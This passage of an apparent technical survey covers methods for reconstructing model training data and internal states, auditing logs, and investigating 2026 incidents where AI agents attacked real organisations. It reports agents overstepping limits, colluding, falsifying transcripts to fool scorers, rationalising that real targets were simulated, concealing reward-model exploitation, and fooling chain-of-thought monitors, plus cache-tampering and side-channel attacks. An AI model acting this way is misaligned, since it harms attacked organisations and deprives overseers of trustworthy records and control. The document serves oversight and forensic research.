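The effect also appeared in small Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe reached about 85%. All these experiments used fine-tuning on artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the same direction might reveal the order of a model's original training data, but they didn't test this. To train the probe, an investigator also needs some facts whose training stage they already know.

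A model can be trained to report this information. After extra training on labelled examples, one model correctly identified 79.8% of the time which of two training stages a new alias came from. Nobody has shown that models can do this without special training, but if they can, they might be able to recognise facts that a developer had recently implanted.

### Tracing descent from the order of the data

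In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider the reverse problem, in which a developer knows the order of her own training data and wants to find out whether someone else's model derives from hers. A palimpsest is a parchment that scribes erased and wrote over, often leaving traces of the old text. Later training similarly weakens a model's memory of earlier texts, so the model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to the texts it saw last. A copy of the model keeps this pattern, even after fine-tuning.

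The test statistic is a rank correlation:

$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big)$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to training text $x_i$, and $t_i$ is the text's place in the training order. Spearman's $\rho$ compares the ranking of the texts by probability with their ranking by training order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

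Suppose a developer trains on five texts, and the suspect model's probabilities for them, ranked from lowest to highest and listed in training order, are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The correlation $\rho$ between training order and rank is then 0.8. If the developer shuffled her data before training, all 120 possible rankings are equally likely for an unrelated model. Eight of them give a correlation of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 7%.

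The shuffling serves the same purpose as the coin flips in the previous section. Developers usually shuffle their data anyway, so they don't have to plan the test in advance or plant anything in the model.

Correlations in practice are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. With a million texts, the same correlation gives a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtract the log-probabilities of an unrelated reference model, which reduces the number of texts needed about tenfold. The best reference is a model trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

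They tested about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data and data order. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the three Pythia models with the weakest results. Their loss on the kind of text they were originally trained on was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 before fine-tuning.

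The method also exposed an apparent labelling mistake. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, lists its training data as the version of the dataset without duplicates. But the model's probabilities correlate with the order of the version with duplicates, at a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

This test doesn't require the suspect model's weights. A developer who can only send prompts to a chatbot can estimate the probabilities from its replies. It's harder if the only evidence is text, such as the posts of a suspected bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for that situation:

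- The developer counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches share more. They write that this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their own results suggest that it takes over a million. The median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million.
- The developer goes back to a late checkpoint, repeats the rest of the training with the data in other orders, and checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. In tests on models with 3 million parameters, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001.

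The second method needs far less text, but so far it has worked well only on tiny models. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with only two reshuffled versions for comparison, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, and a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In the tiny models, the method also lost its power once the other party had fine-tuned the copy on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

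A low p-value shows only that the suspect model is not independent of the original training run. Someone may have copied the weights, or may have trained a new model on text the original wrote. Few developers publish their data, let alone its order, so outsiders can rarely run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, to let others check a claim.

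### What the fine-tuning was about

Investigators who have the weights of both the base and the fine-tuned model can compare them without any of the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and take the hidden states at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then subtract one model's states from the other's and average over the texts:

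$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

where $j$ is the token position and $N$ is the number of texts. Most of what is specific to a single web text cancels out, leaving the shift that fine-tuning caused everywhere.

There are two main ways to read this vector. One is to transplant it into another prompt, as Patchscopes does, and see which words the model predicts. The other is to add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's states while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method gave words such as "culinary". With the second, the model began a text on cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

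The test used 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the rest had learned to give bad advice, play a word game or favor cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered replies, and could also send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences did so for 39%. For specific details, such as what the false facts were, the first agent got a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

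The cat-loving model's training data consisted only of number sequences, but the activation differences still pointed to cats. The differences therefore show what the model learned from training, which may be quite different from what the training texts looked like.

The investigator doesn't need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. Minder and colleagues usually subtracted the states of the chat model they had fine-tuned, but in a test with five sets of false facts they subtracted those of an earlier version from before chat training. The agent did about equally well, even though the difference now also included the effects of chat training.

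The method works best when the fine-tuning is narrow. If every training text is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by always making baking-related words more likely, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by resetting the component of the hidden states along the difference vector to its base-model value. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models they tested better at predicting ordinary text.

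Mixing in unrelated data removes most of the effect. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning texts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the subject on average. The models also learned the false facts less well, though this was a serious problem only for Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or nothing to detect. A developer can therefore hide the subject of fine-tuning with fairly little loss, and failing to find traces is only weak evidence that no fine-tuning took place. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' success in describing activation differences in Taboo models may also depend on how narrowly those models were trained.

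### The proportions of the mixture

Developers usually combine several kinds of data, such as code, news and conversations. In principle, an investigator could estimate the proportions by running a membership test on many samples of each kind and counting the positives. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates them from the direction in which training moved the weights.

Suppose fine-tuning moved a toy model's two weights from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Training on a sports article pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0), and training on a business article pushes them in the direction (0, 1). Along the line from start to finish, the sports push has a length of 0.95 and the business push 0.32. This three-to-one ratio suggests that the developer used three times as many sports articles as business articles.

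In a real model, the effect of a text on the weights changes as training goes on, so it would be better to measure it at several points along the way. Developers rarely release checkpoints, so WARP makes artificial ones, called pseudo-checkpoints, by blending the two sets of weights:

$$\tilde{\theta}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

With $\alpha_t = 0.2$, for example, the pseudo-checkpoint is a fifth of the way from the base model to the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues use 15 of these. At each one, they calculate how strongly each sample text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

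$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-g_i(\tilde{\theta}_t) \cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}, \qquad v_t = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \tilde{\theta}_t$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on text $i$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, hence the minus sign. After rescaling the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint, they average them within each category.

The last step converts the averages into proportions. A simple formula can do this, but a small neural network does it better. To train the network, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on known mixtures for each dataset and model type. They trained the network on 32 of these models at a time and tested it on the other eight.

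The table gives the average error in each category's share, so an error of 0.10 means the estimate is off by ten percentage points. The "loss" columns show results for a membership test that counts a text as training data if fine-tuning lowered its loss by more than a chosen amount.

| Dataset | Assuming equal shares | BERT, loss | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, loss | GPT-2, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
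| SNLI (3 logical relations) | 0.220 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Yelp (5 review ratings) | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Yahoo (10 topics) | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.141 | 0.104 |

WARP's average error was about 25% lower than the membership test's for both models, a smaller reduction than the 35% and 30% that Huang and colleagues give in their text. The membership test was more accurate than WARP on two of the four datasets for each model. On the ten Yahoo topics with GPT-2, WARP was barely better than assuming equal shares. The version of WARP without a trained network had an average error of 0.086 on BERT, higher than the membership test's, although Huang and colleagues write that it beats all the baselines.

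Surprisingly, the pseudo-checkpoints gave smaller average errors than real checkpoints saved during training, which had errors of 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real training path contains random detours, which the straight line between the two models avoids.

These experiments were much smaller and simpler than the training mixtures people usually want to know about. BERT and the version of GPT-2 used here have only about 0.1 billion parameters each, every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and the "kinds of data" were classes within a single dataset. The investigator also needs labelled samples of every category from the same source as the training data. The estimates always add up to 100%, so if a category is missing from the list, its share goes to the others.

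### Recovering the examples themselves

The first researchers to work on model inversion tried to recover a missing fact about a person, as in the 2014 attack on a drug-dosing model. Later researchers tried to recover whole training examples from the weights. Morris and colleagues list several such attempts on relatively simple neural networks, many of them for images (Haim et al., 2022; Balle et al., 2022; Buzaglo et al., 2023).

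These methods follow gradients to adjust the input in small steps, which works for pixels but not for tokens. Research on language models has therefore focused on getting a model to write out passages it has memorised, which recovers single examples but not a dataset.

Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing texts from a large public collection instead of generating them. Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of texts that would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. It has four steps:

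1. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, it labels every text in the collection.
2. The program calculates the gradient for each text at the base model and at several blends of the two models, like WARP's pseudo-checkpoints. To save time, it uses only the last layer and compresses the gradients.
3. It picks the text whose gradient best matches the direction from the current weights to the fine-tuned ones.
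4. It adds further texts one at a time, judging each by the combined gradient of the whole set. Without this step, it would pick many texts that all do the same thing.

To test the method, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on three classification tasks. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and trained a fresh copy of the model on them.

| Accuracy (%) of a model trained on | Random passages | SELECT's passages | The real training data |
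|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| DBPedia (types of subject) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

The random passages also had labels from the fine-tuned model, so the improvement must come from the choice of passages. For Llama models trained on general web pages, the measure was perplexity (lower is better). With the 3-billion-parameter version, SELECT reduced perplexity from 3.31 for random passages to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the real data. With the 1-billion version, SELECT reached 2.61, almost the same as the 2.63 from simply choosing the passages that were easiest to predict.

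Morris and colleagues conclude that they are recovering essential information about the fine-tuning data. That seems right if the aim is to train a similar model, but the chosen texts are barely closer to the originals than random passages are. On AG News, their vocabulary overlap with the real training data was 85.0%, compared with 82.3% for random passages. On the web pages, the texts SELECT chose overlapped with the 3-billion-parameter model's data no more than random passages did. An investigator would learn roughly what kind of data has a similar effect, but couldn't tell a court that the developer had used any particular document.

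### What a dataset would teach a model

Sometimes an investigator has the training data and wants to know what it would do to a model. Harmless-looking data can have hidden effects, as with the number sequences that teach a model to love cats. Hu and colleagues designed SALVE, the search for hidden instructions described in an earlier section, for this purpose. It finds a short prompt that has nearly the same effect as training on the dataset.

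SALVE starts by training a soft prompt of 128 vectors until the unchanged model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then prompts the model to write out its own instructions. The model often replies with something generic, such as that it is a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 64 candidates and keeps the four that best help the model predict the dataset.

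SALVE sometimes reveals effects that a test of the trained model would miss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the number sequences hardly changed the favourite animal of two Llama 3 models, but SALVE still recovered prompts that named the right animal. The models did pick up the preference when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned only their vocabulary vectors, so the dataset contained information that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to transmit.

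They also tried a more realistic kind of data, pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. From 740,000 such pairs, a small model selected 25,000 that fitted a secret instruction to flatter the user, and another 25,000 that fitted an instruction to be malicious. The selected pairs look unrelated to these traits, but models trained on them, including models from other families, acquire the traits. For almost all five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. With randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were almost always generic.

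The recovered prompts contain confabulation, like the output of other verbalisers. One prompt about complimenting people digressed into being "very judgmental about carbs". A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect of a dataset. SALVE needs the dataset and the model as it was before training, so a developer can use it to check data before training on it, but an outsider who has only the finished weights cannot.

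### Asking a language model to read the weights

The most direct approach is to give a network's weights to a capable language model and ask what the network learned. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes how Takehi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra. They trained three small language models, one on English, one on Python code, and one on Japanese in Latin letters. They then removed the parts that connect the models to characters and gave GPT-6 Astra only the middle layers, about 7 million numbers per model. It named the right language in all six attempts, two per model, whereas always answering "English" would have been right twice.

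Kundu trained three similar models and repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, which could do calculations on the weights but not run the models. Claude answered "English" in all 15 sessions, so it was right only in the five where that was the answer. Its analysis of the weights was otherwise good. In every session, it found the attention head that copies repeated text. It also estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the other two only 26 to 38. This difference was a useful clue, but Claude explained it away each time.

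Kundu used different networks and a different language model, so this doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was guessing. But the original result rests on three networks with two attempts each, and Takehi and colleagues reported no controls for answers that come from prior expectations.

Such expectations are a serious problem. In another of Kundu's tests, the networks controlled simple simulated machines, and Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that the networks' shape wouldn't reveal the task. By accident, the new shape matched that of networks for LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found the same problem with small image classifiers. A network that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs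 of animals and vehicles. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "CIFAR-10" for networks that were trained on it, but also for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

Claude did better when it had two models to compare. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of models with 270 million parameters, training one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to agree with whatever the user suggested. Claude picked out the agreeable model from the weights in all six attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra failed all four in the original study. Claude also had the models' vocabulary, which GPT-6 Astra may not have had. Claude used it to check which model's attention heads copied answer labels more strongly, a much narrower question than what a network was trained on. For the broader question, an investigator should first try the language model on networks of the same shape whose training data is known, including some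 trained on unusual data, and see whether its answers change with the data.

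## Using reconstruction to investigate and oversee AI systems

The log is usually the best place to start when finding out what an AI system read before it acted. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own machine and can send email, control a browser and run commands. They compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to see which files changed. The most informative files were the session transcripts, which record the conversation, the model's written reasoning and its tool use.

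An investigator can also replay the session, either by giving the agent the same task again or by feeding the recorded text to the same model. An agent given the same task may do something else. Gruber and Hilgert point out that identical inputs need not leave identical traces, because the model, the machine and the growing context together determine what happens. But if the model processes the recorded text without choosing new words, it goes through nearly the same hidden states as before. Anyone with a complete transcript and the weights can therefore recompute the states, and gains little from having saved copies of them.

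Saved states are valuable when the transcript is missing, when someone may have edited it, or when it never contained everything. In some experimental systems, for example, one agent sends another a short message with its whole KV cache, so that the second agent can use what the first has read. A log of the messages then leaves out most of what the agents exchanged. A malicious agent can send a harmless-looking message with an altered cache, and a monitor that reads only the messages won't detect the change.

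An investigator who has the cache can try the token-by-token search on it. An altered cache may not correspond to any text, so the search may reach a point where no token fits. If the search works on other caches from the same model, this failure is a sign of tampering. Software that transmits the caches can detect changes made in transit with less computation by attaching a keyed hash, a short code computed from the cache and a secret key. The hash doesn't show whether the cache was genuine when the agent sent it.

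### Checking a claimed log

Suppose a company supplies the transcript of a session, and an auditor has hidden states saved at the time. The auditor can use the re-run check, running the transcript through the model once and comparing the states at every position. This is much faster than searching for the text that produced the states, because the model processes all the positions together in a single pass. SIPIT took about 55 seconds per token on Llama-3.1-8B, and at that rate recovering a 1,000-token session would take about 15 hours.

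In the toy model from the section on exact recovery, the true text was "c a b", with states 4, 3 and 3.25. If an edited log has "c b b" instead, the recomputed states are 4, 4 and 3.5. The mismatch begins at the second token, where the edit is. The final state doesn't match either, although the log has the correct token there, because that state depends on everything before it. The auditor can therefore locate the earliest edit immediately, but has to recover the original token at that point before testing the rest. If the company has left out the system prompt, the mismatch begins at the first position.

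A single state from the end of the session, which takes only 8 kilobytes for Llama-3.1-8B, could in principle be used to test the whole log. But changing one digit thousands of tokens earlier may change the last state by less than the rounding error, so it would be safer to save a state every few hundred tokens. Researchers working on verifiable inference use similar comparisons to test whether a rented server ran the promised model on the promised prompt.

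The check depends on who holds the saved states. A company that edits a log can run the edited version through the model and save the new states, which will match perfectly. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the states, or at least a hash of them that the company handed over at the time of the session. The hash commits the company to those exact states, which it can give to an auditor later if asked.

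### Recovering deleted chats from a phone

The best-developed tool for cases with no log is ORISA, which Xu and colleagues built for the deleted phone chats described at the start. It works in four stages:

1. ORISA identifies the model. A phone may hold several model files, but a running app keeps a description of its model in memory, including the number of layers and the type of rounding. ORISA picks the file that matches.
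2. It looks for the list of token numbers. If the app has dropped its pointer to the list, ORISA scans the memory for blocks in which every number falls within the vocabulary and has a valid position attached.
3. It finds the KV cache by its header and size, and matches the entries to the tokens by position and sequence number.
4. It copies the entries into a larger context window, so that the model treats forgotten text as current again, and loads everything into a fresh copy of the model.

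The researchers tested 60 sessions, using ten apps, three small models and context windows of 256 and 512 tokens. They filled each session with about 1,050 tokens, mostly invented project notes containing details, such as a PIN, that the model couldn't have learned in training. Then they deleted the chat and copied the app's memory. The 38% average for older tokens combines rates of 16% to 24% with the smaller window and 37% to 74% with the larger one.

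These windows are tiny, and the chats were only two to four times as long, so the results don't show how much of a week's conversation would be preserved. Xu and colleagues also report that the revived sessions retained 169.6% of the original knowledge, but that figure is the number of notes the revived model could list as a percentage of those still inside the original window. The researchers entered 94 notes on average, and the revived model listed about half of them.

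In an app called ChatterUI, the recovered tokens included the description the user had written for a custom character. The app keeps this description in the model's context window as a permanent instruction. An investigator can therefore learn how a suspect set up the model as well as what the suspect asked it.

The token list and the cache record the same conversation, so an investigator can check one against the other. ORISA only matches them by their labels. Recomputing the cache from the tokens would be a stronger test and could reveal whether someone had altered the list. This is harder once a chat has overflowed the model's context window, because the model computed the older remaining cache entries from text that may no longer exist.

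Copying the memory is also harder in a real case, because the researchers had administrator access to their test phone, while the police would have to break into a suspect's. Xu and colleagues assume an ordinary suspect who only presses "delete". They argue that even a specially written app has to keep enough information to continue the conversation, however well it disguises that information. That is true during the chat, but an app could overwrite the memory as soon as the user deletes the chat, leaving ORISA nothing to recover.

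Each question put to the revived session becomes part of its context and can influence later answers. Xu and colleagues note that the investigator can always go back to the state as recovered. It would be sensible to do that before each new line of questioning, and to keep a record of every question.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

In an audit, the developer normally has the full transcript and wants to know why the model behaved as it did. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such transcripts, each involving a different language, using their natural language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into a written description. The descriptions referred to the reply's language long before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near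 zero.

In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for slight hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

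The descriptions suggested where to look, and the faulty data then confirmed the idea independently. Retraining the model without those examples would have been stronger evidence that they caused the fault. The autoencoder may not have been necessary, because an engineer might have thought of translated prompts after reading the transcripts.

The researchers also investigated a false report. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked whether the model had computed the answer in advance by using an attribution graph,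 which estimates which internal features influenced an output. The graph indicated that it had, and that it relied on its own answer more than on the tool's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

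| What the auditor could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Could find the hidden motive, which earlier tools had not done reliably | No reliable improvement |
| Only the early training data, including the invented study | No improvement, as searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | More successful audits | No reliable improvement |

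(A sparse autoencoder is an older tool that breaks a hidden state down into a sum of learned features.)

In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of its states, some of which referred to this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't help find many more of them. Auditors did better with only the early data than with all of it, because they mostly searched the later data when they had it.

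There are two reasons for caution. First, the autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained information about the invented study, and it may have supplied some of that information itself. Li and colleagues found the same problem with other verbalisers. It matters less here because the auditor only needed to find out what the model knew, and a copy of the model is a reasonable place to look. Second, the researchers changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from hidden states, which the earlier scheme had undervalued. They finalised the new scheme before marking all the runs, but the change probably favoured the new tool.

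### What investigators used in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during several tests of the agents' hacking skills. Most of the published evidence about why they did so comes from transcripts.

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. Because there was so much text, the three investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

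The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the investigators, published the same report. It adds that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

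Saved hidden states might not have exposed these false commands. If the model wrote the command shown in the transcript but the machine ran a different one, the transcript would still match the model's states. The investigator would need records from the machine that ran the command. Saved states would be more useful against agents that edit transcripts afterwards, which these agents also wanted to do but hadn't managed by July 13.

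The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with agents from two companies. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and one invented false identities to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes automated scanning of the transcripts followed by expert review. At that stage, AISI couldn't be certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world.

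Anthropic faced the same question about four incidents of its own, and its September 2026 assessment also examined hidden states for two of them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access during a hacking exercise. It did have access, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

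Much of the evidence for this change of mind required only text. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

The evidence from hidden states is weaker. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a sign that it was real, although the nearby text did not. Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely a state resembles the average state that comes before a given word. It detected traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched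 sentences.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The 19% is especially hard to interpret because the assessment gives no comparison figure. One description refers to a "real" payment page, which might mean only that the page had loaded properly. Running the autoencoder on exercises that really were simulated would show how often such signs appear when nothing real is involved.

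The assessment has a similar problem with a second model, an unreleased one that broke into an outside company's system. The researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 of 300 answers it said no but carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 10 of those 210. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But the model said no and then stopped in only 15 answers, and at the same rate fewer than one of those would be expected to show rationalisation. Finding none is therefore weak evidence of a difference, unless the comparison also included many answers to other questions.

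Changing the transcript and letting the model continue gave clearer results. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the signs. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of cases. A model's doubts can evidently be too weak to change what it does, and Anthropic found this without decoding a hidden state.

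A model's written reasoning can also mislead its overseers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This weakness also matters to OpenAI, whose report on the Hugging Face attack includes more monitoring of chains of thought in its plan of action.

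### From what a model saw to what it intended

Even a perfect reconstruction of the input doesn't show how the model interpreted it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. An investigator who had recovered only the company's web pages from the model's states might conclude that the model had knowingly broken into an unrelated company's system. When the researchers questioned the model, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission.

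Further experiments supported this explanation. Without any changes, the model kept engaging with the company's site in 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the company was a genuine, long-established business barely changed this (67%). A notice prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Whether the model kept engaging apparently depended on what it believed about permission.

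A model's own answers are unreliable evidence of such beliefs. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it always answered that nobody had. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test claims about belief more directly by checking whether their autoencoder could detect that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion itself, so they changed things that ought to affect it. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The references also became more frequent when the researchers added a vector associated with being tested to the hidden states, and less frequent when they subtracted it. In seven evaluations,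 the descriptions referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it in its own text.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions follow something related to suspicion, but they don't give the probability that a model suspected anything in a particular session. The autoencoder also missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript, and even the states right next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

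Sampling is hard to avoid because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An investigator therefore has to choose which positions to describe, and may choose the wrong ones.

Some information may also be in a form that no verbaliser can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which a developer can plant in a model and which the model itself may be unable to describe. An operator might also train a model to make its states harder to interpret. This would hinder tools that describe states much more than it would hinder a check of a claimed log, which compares two sets of numbers without anyone needing to understand them. However, the auditor would need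 the retrained model's exact weights, which the operator might refuse to provide.

The corroboration an investigator should ask for depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The model read this text | A match at every position, using states that the log's owner could not have replaced |
| The agent ran this command | Records from the machine or network that carried it out, stored where the agent could not reach them |
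| Something in the input caused the behaviour | Many continuations from the same point, with only that thing changed |
| A fault in training caused the behaviour | The faulty data, and if possible a model trained without it |
| The model believed or suspected something | Agreement between different kinds of tool, a comparison with cases where the belief should be absent, and a change in behaviour when the investigator changes the relevant evidence |

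## Protecting stored internal states from reconstruction

An auditor and a thief can use the same reconstruction methods. They differ mainly in whether they have permission to read the states, so an operator first needs to know where outsiders could get hold of those states.

### Where states leave protected memory

The states are hardest to reach while they are inside the chip that runs the model, but serving many customers cheaply requires moving them elsewhere. When a graphics card runs out of room, the software moves KV caches to ordinary memory, disks or a shared storage pool. Some services process the prompt on one machine and write the reply on another, so they have to send the cache between them. If several companies run different parts of a model, each passes hidden states to the next.

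Providers also save computation by sharing caches between customers. If two prompts begin with the same text, the second reply can start sooner because part of its cache already exists. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which one customer used these differences in response time to find out whether another had sent a particular prompt, and to reconstruct it. A service can limit sharing to customers with the same cache salt, a value it mixes into the label of each cache entry.

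Luo and colleagues doubt that timing attacks are practical. Common serving software stores caches in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block before seeing any speed-up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possible blocks. Their argument is strong for unfamiliar text, but an attacker who already knows 15 of the 16 tokens, as might happen with a standard form with one blank, needs at most 100,000 guesses.

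### Electromagnetic signals from small devices

Running a model on one's own device avoids these risks, but the chip still gives off physical signals. A graphics card's power draw, for example, can reveal something about a recurrent state (described in an earlier section). Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues studied electromagnetic signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, while it ran LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, 2026).

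In 97.2% of cases, their classifier identified which of 50 health and privacy words the model was writing. A second program estimated the model's last hidden state from the signal, then used the public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens. For words in its training set, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words outside the training set, the correct token was in the top 100 in 67% of recordings but almost never in the top five. That may suggest a subject, but it doesn't identify the word.

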